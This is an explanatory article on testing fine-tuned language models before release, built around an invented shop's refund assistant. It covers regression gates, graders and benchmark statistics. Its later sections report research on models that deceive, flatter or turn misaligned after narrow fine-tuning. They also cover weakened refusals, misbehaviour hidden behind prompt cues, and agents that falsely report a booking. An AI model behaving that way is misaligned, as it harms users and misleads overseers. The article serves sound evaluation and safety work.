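# Evaluation gates for fine-tuned language models: benchmark regression tests, rubrics, groundedness checks and the limits of automated judges

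## What is an evaluation gate, and what does it protect?

An evaluation gate is a set of tests, with a stated decision rule, that a new version of a language model must pass before it replaces the version in use. The term also covers products built on a model, such as a customer-service assistant. Programmers have run regression tests on ordinary software for decades to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Language models need such tests for the same reason, but the tests are harder to write because a good answer can be worded in many ways, nobody can predict from a model's internals how it will answer a given question, and the same model may answer the same question differently each time.

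Customers cannot always choose when to update a model. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, retires the models it offers to developers on published dates, usually with at least six months' notice, and a customised version is retired with its underlying model. The company advises customers to send representative requests to the old and new models and compare the results before switching. This comparison is most of a gate, but it lacks a rule for deciding whether the new model passes. OpenAI is also closing its self-service platform for customising models, and even existing customers will be unable to start new jobs there from 6 January 2027. Customisation continues with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Demand for these models is growing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). An organisation that adapts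 one has no supplier to test the result for it.

### Fine-tuning, retrieval and a refund assistant

The example throughout is an invented online shop. It refunds purchases within 30 days of delivery, but gives only store credit for clearance items. An assistant built on a language model answers customers' questions about this policy. Its answers are correct but long, and the team wants shorter ones.

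A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and what it writes depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, adjusting its weights again. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply example questions with the answers they want, and training makes similar answers more likely. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists four steps: build the set of examples, upload it, run the training job and evaluate the result. It requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty well-made ones. Developers should also prepare their tests before training and hold back some examples, so that they can test the model on questions it was not trained on. In reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI's *Model optimization* also covers, the developer defines a grader that scores the model's own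 attempts, and the scores guide the training.

The shop's team writes eighty short answers and trains the model on sixty of them, all about refunds. This training changes weights the model also uses for everything else, so it may affect more than the length of its answers.

The assistant is a retrieval system, which fetches documents and has a model answer from them, so the model does not need to have memorized the refund policy. Software splits the shop's policy pages into passages and builds a searchable index. When a customer asks a question, the system finds the best-matching passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Many engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Groundedness is the degree to which the documents support the claims in the answer. Microsoft's developer guidance gives the example of a legal assistant that cites statutes and could draw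 on outdated or misfiled ones.

Two runs of the same question can still differ. The familiar cause is sampling, in which the model computes a probability for each possible next token and the software picks one partly by chance. Developers can make the software always pick the likeliest token by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but the answers can still vary. Horace He asked an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts, as he reports in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

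He traces the variation to rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can alter the last few digits. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects that order. One customer's answer therefore depends on how busy the server is. When He replaced the relevant code with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test. Most teams use a hosted model without changing how it is served, so they can learn rather little from one pass or failure on a single question.

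### The parts of a gate

The baseline is the version now in use, and the candidate is the changed version proposed to replace it. Both answer the same test cases, each consisting of an input, its conditions and a definition of success. The cases are frozen, meaning that nobody edits them between the two runs. A grader marks each answer. Thresholds set how good the marks must be, and the decision rule determines what happens when the marks meet or miss them, such as releasing the candidate or holding it back. One of the shop's cases might be the question "Can I return a kettle that came three weeks ago?", together with the current policy page. The answer succeeds if it says yes and gives the 30-day limit.

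Freezing the test cases guards against false improvements. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that editing a case while keeping its old scores can create an apparent improvement by removing whatever made the case difficult. It therefore treats any change to the request, the starting conditions, the permitted tools or the checking program as a new case with a new version number. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing programs that sort text into categories, stores its test set with a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Its pilot ran four successive versions of a classifier on the same fixed set and found 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, meaning things an earlier version did acceptably and a later one did worse. Of these, 11 were serious enough to block a release.

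The team also has to keep the baseline version runnable. Jarmak argues that a table of last year's scores is not enough, because the software and services around a model change. If the old version now fails cases it used to pass, the test set-up may be at fault, and the team should hold the release until it knows whether that is the cause.

An average score can hide the regressions a gate is meant to catch. If a candidate fixes ten cases that the baseline failed and breaks ten that it passed, the two scores are equal, but customers who depend on the ten broken cases are worse off. *AgentDevel* (2026), a scheme for software that revises itself, therefore bases its decision on changes in individual cases. It keeps one official version, produces one candidate at a time, and promotes or discards the candidate after counting the cases that went from fail to pass and those that went from pass to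 fail, which are called negative flips.

Because answers vary, each case needs several attempts, and the team must say how it will count them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that the maker of the Claude models published in January 2026, distinguishes two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds; pass^k is the chance that all of them do. For a system that succeeds three times in four on each attempt, and with attempts independent of one another,

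pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, while pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

The 98% may be good enough for a programmer who can look over three proposed fixes and keep the best. A shop has reason to care about the 42%, because a customer asks about a refund once and acts on the reply. However, when the strict measure is applied to many cases with many repeats, the grader is likely to make a mistake somewhere and block a sound candidate.

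Jarmak wants teams to record the decision rule before the comparison starts, since otherwise they can excuse a regression in a release they like and reject another release for the same regression. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds that a rule should name the action that follows from a result, because otherwise even well-designed tests may change nothing. Teams can also test the gate by planting a fault. In *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026), researchers deliberately spoiled the instructions given to a ticket-handling system. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of tickets and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the system on both. A subtler change lowered compliance by only 8 and 2 points, and the gate again rejected the system on both. This is good evidence that the gate works as designed,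 but weaker evidence about how it handles real updates, where nobody has chosen the faults in advance.

Jarmak acknowledges that the research supporting repeated trials comes from public benchmarks, and that no study in the review measures whether passing a team's own gate predicts reliable service afterwards.

### Three kinds of grader

Anthropic sorts graders into code, language models and people, and most gates mix them.

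| Grader | A check on the refund assistant | Good for | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The answer has fewer than 60 words and contains "30 days" | Cheap, fast, repeatable checks of definite facts | Rejects good answers in an unforeseen wording |
| Language model (an LLM judge) | The retrieved page supports every claim about the policy | Free text with many acceptable forms | Verdicts can vary between runs and need checking against people's |
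| Human | The returns manager decides whether a short answer would mislead | Expert judgement, and a standard for checking the other graders | Slow and expensive; experts disagree |

The advice is to use code wherever it will do, a language model where it will not, and people sparingly, to validate the rest. But code can also mark correct answers wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader marked 96.12 wrong because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After the bugs were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. This kind of error is especially likely when a team fine-tunes for brevity, because the wording is meant to change. If the shop's old check looks for the phrase "within 30 days of delivery", a candidate that writes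 "You have 30 days" will fail even though its answer isn't wrong, so somebody has to read the failed answers.

The final message from an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, may state that a flight is booked when the database holds no reservation, so Anthropic advises checking the database. In the guide's example, a support agent pays out refunds. Code checks that the refund went through, that the amount was within the limit and that the conversation took no more than ten turns, while an LLM judge assesses whether the agent explained the outcome clearly and followed the policy it had looked up. The invented shop's assistant only answers questions, so its answers are the only outcome to check.

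### Capability tests and regression tests

A capability test measures what a system can do. In Anthropic's scheme, it should start with a low pass rate, because a test the system already passes gives developers nothing to work towards. A regression test checks that the system can still do what it did before, so it should pass nearly every time. A 30% pass rate is therefore a reasonable start on a capability test, while a fall from 99% to 93% on a regression test means that something has probably broken.

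Capability tests become regression tests, or "graduate" in the guide's word, as the system improves. Suppose the shop writes twenty questions about mixed orders, where a customer wants to return a clearance kettle and a full-price toaster together. At first the assistant passes four. The team improves the search and the instructions until it passes nineteen, then moves the questions into the regression suite, to run on every later update. A candidate that passes fifteen would have been an improvement in the early weeks, but now the team has reason to hold the release. The team also needs harder capability questions, because the graduated ones no longer show progress.

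Neither suite has to be large at first. Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, and Jarmak would begin with five to ten. Small sets are enough early on because early changes tend to have large effects. A mature product needs many more cases, because a change may shift results by only a few points. A suite also needs to be balanced from the start. When Anthropic taught Claude to search the web, its testers included questions that called for a search and questions that did not, because testing only questions that needed a search would have rewarded searching for everything. The shop's suite likewise needs some questions to which the right answer is long. If every case rewards a short answer, training and testing will both favour an assistant that leaves things out.

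### The model and the product around it

Model-level evaluation tests the model alone on fixed tasks, while system-level evaluation tests the whole product, including its instructions, retrieval and tools. Microsoft treats them as separate processes with separate data, and the shop can see why by looking at two faults.

Nearly all of the sixty training answers mention 30 days, so the candidate may have learned to write "30 days" regardless of what the retrieved page contains. As long as the real policy is 30 days, tests of the whole product will still pass, because the memorised and retrieved figures match. In a model-level test case, we can supply a made-up page with a 45-day limit and check which number the candidate gives.

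The opposite fault is outside the model. If the shop cuts its limit to 14 days but the job that rebuilds the search index fails, the assistant will keep retrieving the old page and repeating it accurately. Model-level tests will still pass, because they give the model the current page. Only a test that starts from a customer's question and runs through the live index will catch the wrong answer. Microsoft's list of things to test in such a data pipeline includes stale data, mismatched versions and empty tables.

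In the second case, nobody had changed the model. Zhou therefore reruns the frozen suite after a change to the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or, if the change is large, the documents. Jarmak would record all these components for every release, because a result filed under the model's name alone omits much of what teams change. For the fine-tune, the shop should keep everything except the weights constant. If the candidate then differs from the baseline by more than the ordinary variation between runs, the training is the likely cause.

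### Where intended behaviour is written down

None of these tests can begin until someone has said what the system should do. This may be recorded in a published specification, a company policy or a collection of examples. The best-known specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should follow instructions, handle risky requests and treat the truth. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that one use of the Model Spec is to help people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The Model Spec covers the model, not the entire product, and it is partly a target because OpenAI usually writes it for up to three months ahead. Models also depart from it because training can accidentally teach the wrong thing, cannot cover every situation, and may produce right answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations.

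Tests based on a long specification can still cover each clause thinly. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) wrote 596 test conversations for 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per clause, and call the result a "low-resolution view". Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. A written rule also does not guarantee compliance. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of models against their makers' own specifications, notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model more sycophantic, contrary to what OpenAI's document already required. Some breaches are hard to detect. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives the example of a user who does not recognise manipulation.

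For a small team the specification may be a single page, and writing test cases is a good way to find gaps in it. Anthropic observes that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an unusual case differently. Its standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop's instruction for the fine-tune was "shorter answers, same facts", but nobody wrote down which facts. When a customer asks about returning a clearance kettle, the candidate replies that returns are open for 30 days. The reply passes every automated check in the table because it is under 60 words, contains "30 days" and is supported by the retrieved page. But it doesn't mention that the refund will be store credit, and the customer expected money. The gate can catch that omission only after the returns manager has added a line to the specification requiring replies to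 say when a refund is not in cash.

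## What can an update change besides what it was meant to change?

Someone testing refund answers might find the missing store credit, because that fault concerns refunds. But fine-tuning can also cause faults in areas unrelated to its subject, such as the assistant's French, its arithmetic or its refusal to write a fake receipt, because the model uses the same weights for everything.

In supervised fine-tuning, the software takes an example question x with its wanted answer y, and computes the probability that the model gives to each token of that answer. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

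loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. The software shifts each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, then goes on to the next examples. Only the shop's sixty answers enter the sum. If a shift shortens refund answers and also spoils the French, the loss falls all the same. Many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. This makes training cheaper, but the added weights still take part in every answer.

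*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an extreme case, in which a model assigns a share β of its probability to old behaviour and 1 − β to new. If the model trains only on new examples, its loss is lowest at β = 0, because any probability left on the old behaviour is unavailable to the new. Real models, however, can distinguish a refund question from a request for French, and their training stops long before the loss reaches its minimum. Forgetting is therefore usually partial, and it is hard to predict which abilities will suffer.

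### Lost skills and changed habits

Researchers call the loss of older abilities catastrophic forgetting, and they have mostly measured it as a fall in factual accuracy, which can miss other large losses. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models for legal and medical work and compared each with its original on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored 0.4% higher on a knowledge test and 0.7% higher on a test of following instructions. But its scores on tasks in other languages fell by 16.4%, a drop that a gate using only the first two tests would have missed.

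The largest losses were often in habits. These are the average changes after supervised training on legal data, relative to the original models:

| What changed | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |
| Coverage of the relevant information | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |

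Thede and colleagues acknowledge that whether a change is a loss depends on the product. The shop wants shorter answers, but coverage also fell in the two model families whose answers shrank most, which is the clearance-kettle problem on a larger scale. Llama models also became 9.2% worse at producing output in a required format, which matters when another program has to read the answer. The Gemma models' tendency to attempt requests with missing details fell by 54.9%.

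With matched data, supervised training caused an average loss of 12.7%, compared with 2.7% for direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Replacing the legal examples with general ones gave no consistent improvement, so a team can't assume that broad, ordinary data is safe.

### Weakened refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of that training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models for a single pass on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, both public collections of everyday instructions and answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave clearly harmful answers to 5.5% of harmful requests before training on Alpaca and 31.8% afterwards. Dolly raised the rate from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose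 from below 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals in newer models too. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 such fine-tunes of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. With LoRA on seven of the models, compliance rose by at least that much in all 21 runs on Alpaca, 18 of 21 on Dolly, and 15 of 21 on a set of coding instructions. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, but the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B.

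The subject of the training data is only a rough guide to whether a model will become less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in two models after training on the same maths problems. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, kept refusing in the runs by Cao and colleagues. Differences in the training settings or the test requests may explain the conflict. Harmful compliance also varied by a median of 5 points, and by as much as 26, when Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and data but different random seeds. The shop therefore needs to test the model again after retraining, even if the recipe hasn't changed.

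Fine-tunes with weakened refusals still carried the information that a request was harmful. The researchers tested this with probes, simple classifiers that here used a model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tunes. At the last token of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tunes, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, although probes can't show whether a model uses the information. Just before the model begins its answer, the fine-tunes with weakened refusals kept a median of only 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% in the others. A candidate might therefore pass a test that asks it to label harmful requests and still comply with them.

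General benchmarks can miss a loss of safety, so testing for one requires sending the model harmful requests and reading its replies. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning of Kimi-Audio, a model that takes spoken questions, raised its rate of compliance with harmful requests by 53 percentage points but lowered its score on a reasoning benchmark by only 5. The shop's customers can type anything into the chat box, including a request for help with a false damage claim, so its test suite needs some requests that the assistant should refuse.

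### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so that it helps users who ask for something harmful, but it can also make the model offer harm unprompted. Researchers described this second effect in February 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security hole and no warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of open questions unrelated to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

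Two of their control experiments narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Since the insecure code was identical, Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent behind the answers matters, and that the model generalises from an assistant that secretly harms its users.

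Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% rate comes from eight questions the original team picked after seeing which gave interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. Using 240 prompts of their own, they reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

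Smaller models are not immune, however. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, of which insecure code was only one. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, on subjects outside the training data. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ after, its score is

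Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averages ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Part of Ministral's score may be lost ability, because it also fell nearly 7 points on capability tests. And each model trained only once on each dataset, so the ranking could shift with other seeds.

The more useful result for a gate is that models with the same overall rate can still behave differently. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

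Studies disagree on whether stopping training early avoids the problem. Betley and colleagues tested an open Qwen model every ten steps and found that task skill and misalignment kept rising together, so they doubt that stopping early would help. But in five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect, they found a point at which the model had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no statistically significant misalignment. A small real effect may still have been present at that point. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned for a similar or lower training loss. A team can find a suitable stopping point only by testing versions saved during training.

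Inspecting the training data is not enough to rule out unintended changes. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, then removed every sequence containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

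The shop has some reason to be calm, because Domingues and colleagues also made harmless versions of twelve of their datasets, with the same questions but good answers, and these caused almost no misalignment. But if the shop's sixty short answers regularly leave out the bad news about store credit, they very mildly resemble the data that did cause misalignment, though none of these experiments used data with such mild flaws.

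### Does distance from the old model predict forgetting?

Testing for faults this scattered is expensive, so a warning sign that needs only the new task would be worth having. The main candidate is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. For a question x with possible answers y,

KL(old ‖ new) = Σ p_old(y | x) log [p_old(y | x) / p_new(y | x)].

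The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the old model's usual answers become unlikely under the new one. Suppose the old assistant opens half its replies with "Yes" and half with "Thanks for asking", and fine-tuning changes those shares to 90% and 10%. The divergence for the opening is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that how much a model forgets is determined by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, averaged over questions from the new task. They had observed that reinforcement learning damages old skills less than supervised training does. Reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts, so it mostly shifts probability among outputs the model already produces, while supervised examples may pull it towards wording it would never have used. To test the idea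 on a small scale, they trained a small network on pictures of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even. A curve based on KL accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far its weights had moved. For language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

In their most convincing experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues directly changed how far training moved the network from its original outputs. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally right. They calculated the set closest to the original network's outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. They have not explained why a larger shift on the new task harms performance on the old ones, or tested the largest models.

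In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on general-knowledge questions, supervised training raised its score on that task by 11.1 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the task score by 14.6 points with no average loss on the others. But across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and supervised runs with lower divergence sometimes forgot more. A small Llama trained on its own earlier answers had a lower divergence than one trained on a bigger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but lost more points (34.6 against 28.9). They estimated the divergence from 100 examples, so some of this may be measurement error.

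Later work has not resolved the disagreement. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), safety and helpfulness scores fall as the divergence grows. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive relation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, with each figure based on only six fine-tunes. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) instead examines damage to the groups of internal components that carry out a skill, so far in one small model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tries to predict regressions on individual questions. It finds that measures of this kind help most with harder maths and code, while the new model's confidence predicts regressions better on multiple-choice questions.

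KL divergence seems to capture the broad difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training, but it is much less reliable for choosing between two supervised fine-tunes, which is the choice the shop is likely to face. The shop also changed the wording of its answers on purpose, so the divergence would be large even if the model had lost nothing of value.

### Changes that leave the fine-tune alone

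The shop's sixty examples train one base model. When the supplier retires it, the team has to repeat the training on a newer one, and customers also get every other difference between the two base models. Newer models are usually better on average but still get some questions wrong that older ones got right. In an example from Sheng and Lu, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen3 named the howler monkey. An update can also raise accuracy while making a model more fragile. In the *Alteron* pilot, retraining a text classifier raised its accuracy on one dataset from 46% to 73%, but among sentences that both versions labelled correctly, the share whose label stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. Changes to how a model is served can cause regressions too. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, caused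 one of the pilot's sixteen regressions.

Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, can alone change a model's results. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo without fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 1.8% of requests under one system prompt and 5.5% under another. A new prompt can also expose an existing fault. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to answer inside a Python template, misaligned answers became more common, even in models that had seemed unaffected. Changing the document index can also affect results. If the shop splits its pages differently and the store-credit rule ends up in a separate passage, the search may stop returning it for questions about kettles.

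The supplier of a hosted model may change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy on 500 questions about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested non-primes, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. They concluded that the model's behavior had changed and that the study had mistaken this for a lost ability.

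"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" later added non-primes to its test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell sharply, from 84% to 51%. The paper traced part of this fall to the June version being less inclined to work step by step when the prompt asked for it. It also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the study did not check whether the code inside was correct. Critics were right that this result is weak evidence of programming skill. But a company whose software ran the output directly would still have had a broken product, so a gate should catch such a change whatever its cause.

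### Remedies during training

The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old kinds of examples into the new training data. Qi and colleagues added refusal examples to the Alpaca dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 of them, and to 19.7% with 500. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original model's 5.5%. Replay also lengthens training, and somebody has to decide in advance which behaviour to protect.

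Another approach penalises distance from the old model, either in its outputs, with a KL term in the training objective, or in its weights. This usually means a smaller gain on the new task. Thede and colleagues saw this trade-off both when they blended the old and new weights and when they restricted training with LoRA. Chen and colleagues found that a KL penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their reinforcement-learning runs. Supervised training did benefit from having the model write fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data, but this adds the work of generating and checking them.

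Compatibility training is meant to reduce regressions in individual answers. MUSCLE (Echterhoff et al., 2024) trains an adapter between model versions to reduce negative flips, which adds a training job to the update.

A team cannot tell beforehand which of these methods will work. *CFA* (2026) compares several on models that handle images and text. With a KL penalty, the worst loss on older benchmarks was 7.8% in one setting and 36.0% in another. A penalty on changes to important weights matched the best method on a medical task with a 2-billion-parameter model, but the loss was 94.1% on the same task with a 4-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method kept the loss under 10% in all nine settings.

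A remedy can also hide a fault without removing it. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which treated models passed the standard questions for emergent misalignment but misbehaved when the prompt contained a particular cue. Prompts that look like the training data are a sensible place to look for such cues. The shop can ask the candidate model its unrelated questions twice, once plainly and once in the layout of the sixty refund examples.

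## How can a real drop on a benchmark be told from noise?

A candidate that faces hundreds of unrelated questions will nearly always get some wrong that the baseline got right. Training causes some of these losses and chance causes others, because a model's answers vary between runs. Suppose the shop tests both versions on a benchmark, here a fixed set of 1,000 questions with known answers, covering French, arithmetic and general knowledge. The baseline gets 820 right and the candidate 805, a drop of 1.5 points. The team has to decide whether training or chance caused the drop.

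### What the two averages leave out

Very different updates can lower a score from 820 to 805. The candidate may have started failing 15 questions and fixed none, or started failing 195 and fixed 180. To find out which happened, the team compares the two models' answers to each question.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 775 | 45 | 820 |
| Baseline wrong | 30 | 150 | 180 |
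| Total | 805 | 195 | 1,000 |

The candidate has 45 negative flips, but 30 gains offset some of them, so the net loss is only 15 answers. If most of the 45 were in French, the shop's French-speaking customers would have a problem that nobody could guess from a 1.5-point drop in the overall score.

The negative flip rate is the share of items that go from right to wrong after an update, but papers calculate it differently. Sheng and Lu divide by the number of items the old model got right, while others divide by the total number of items. If the old model got 820 of 1,000 items right and the new model gets 45 of those wrong, the rate is 5.5% by the first method and 4.5% by the second. The difference is larger when the old model is weak. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the weakest old model in Sheng and Lu's study solved 43, and the update broke at least ten of them. That is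 at least 23% of the problems the old model had solved, or at least 6% of the whole set.

The study covers six updates of open models on six benchmarks. Five are ordinary updates between models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the sixth is the much bigger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Average accuracy rose in all six, by 4 to 29 points. But after each of the five ordinary updates, the new model failed between 17 and 40 programming tasks on the MBPP benchmark that the old model had solved. Each old model had solved between 121 and 296 of the tasks.

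If a team could predict which items will flip, it could test only those. Sheng and Lu tested several possible predictors, including the old model's low confidence on a question. They scored each by how often it ranked an item that flipped above one that stayed right, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low confidence scored 0.74 to 0.84 on a large multiple-choice benchmark but only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval. None of the other predictors they tried was best on every task or for every update.

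They also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. This fixed some regressions but lost some correct new answers. Of the three cases they highlight, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. For now, a team has to run the questions to find out which ones the update broke.

### Comparing the versions question by question

To judge the drop, give each question a score of 1 if the candidate lost it, −1 if the candidate gained it and 0 if nothing changed. With b = 45 losses, c = 30 gains and N = 1,000 questions, the average of these scores is the drop:

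drop = (b − c) / N = 15 / 1,000 = 1.5 points.

The variance of the scores is (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)². The second term is tiny here, so the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the drop, is close to

√(b + c) / N = √75 / 1,000 ≈ 0.87 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.2 to 3.2 points. The candidate could therefore be anywhere from slightly better than the baseline to about 3 points worse.

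Someone who knew only the two totals would have to treat them as results from two separate sets of questions. The standard error would then be

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.805 × 0.195 / 1,000) ≈ 1.75 points,

twice as large. This formula allows for the chance that one version happened to get easier questions. Both versions answered the same ones, so most of that luck cancels. An unpaired comparison would need about 4,000 questions to be as precise as the paired one is with 1,000.

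The statistician Quinn McNemar worked out a test for paired results in 1947. Only the 75 questions on which the versions disagree matter to it. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least 45 losses in 75 tosses:

p = Σ C(75, k) / 2⁷⁵, summed from k = 45 to 75, ≈ 0.053.

This is the exact one-sided form, which tests only for losses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, recommend it for checking altered language models. By convention a result is significant when p is below 0.05, so this drop is just short of significant. If one of the gains had been a loss, there would have been 46 losses and 29 gains, and p would have been about 0.03. Kübler and colleagues use the 5% threshold but attach no deeper meaning to it.

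The same drop can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many answers changed:

| Lost | Gained | Drop | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 1.5 points | 0.00003 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.5 points | 0.002 |
| 45 | 30 | 1.5 points | 0.053 |
| 195 | 180 | 1.5 points | 0.23 |

A fixed rule such as "hold any candidate that drops more than one point" would treat all four alike. McNemar's test is also limited, because it only compares the number of losses with the number of gains. A candidate that loses 100 questions and gains 100 others has a p-value of about 0.53, so someone still has to read the 100 questions it lost.

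### When a drop is not significant

A team that releases every candidate with p above 0.05 would release this one, although the candidate may be 3 points worse. The rule also makes it easier to pass a poor test. Kübler and colleagues give an approximate formula for power, the chance that the test detects a real loss:

power = 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N / f)).

Here δ is the true drop, f is the share of items that flip in either direction, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the candidate is truly 2 points worse and 7.5% of items flip, a test with 1,000 questions will detect the loss about 75% of the time. With 100 questions it will do so about 18% of the time. (Comparisons scored by an LLM judge need a separate calculation, because the judge makes errors too.)

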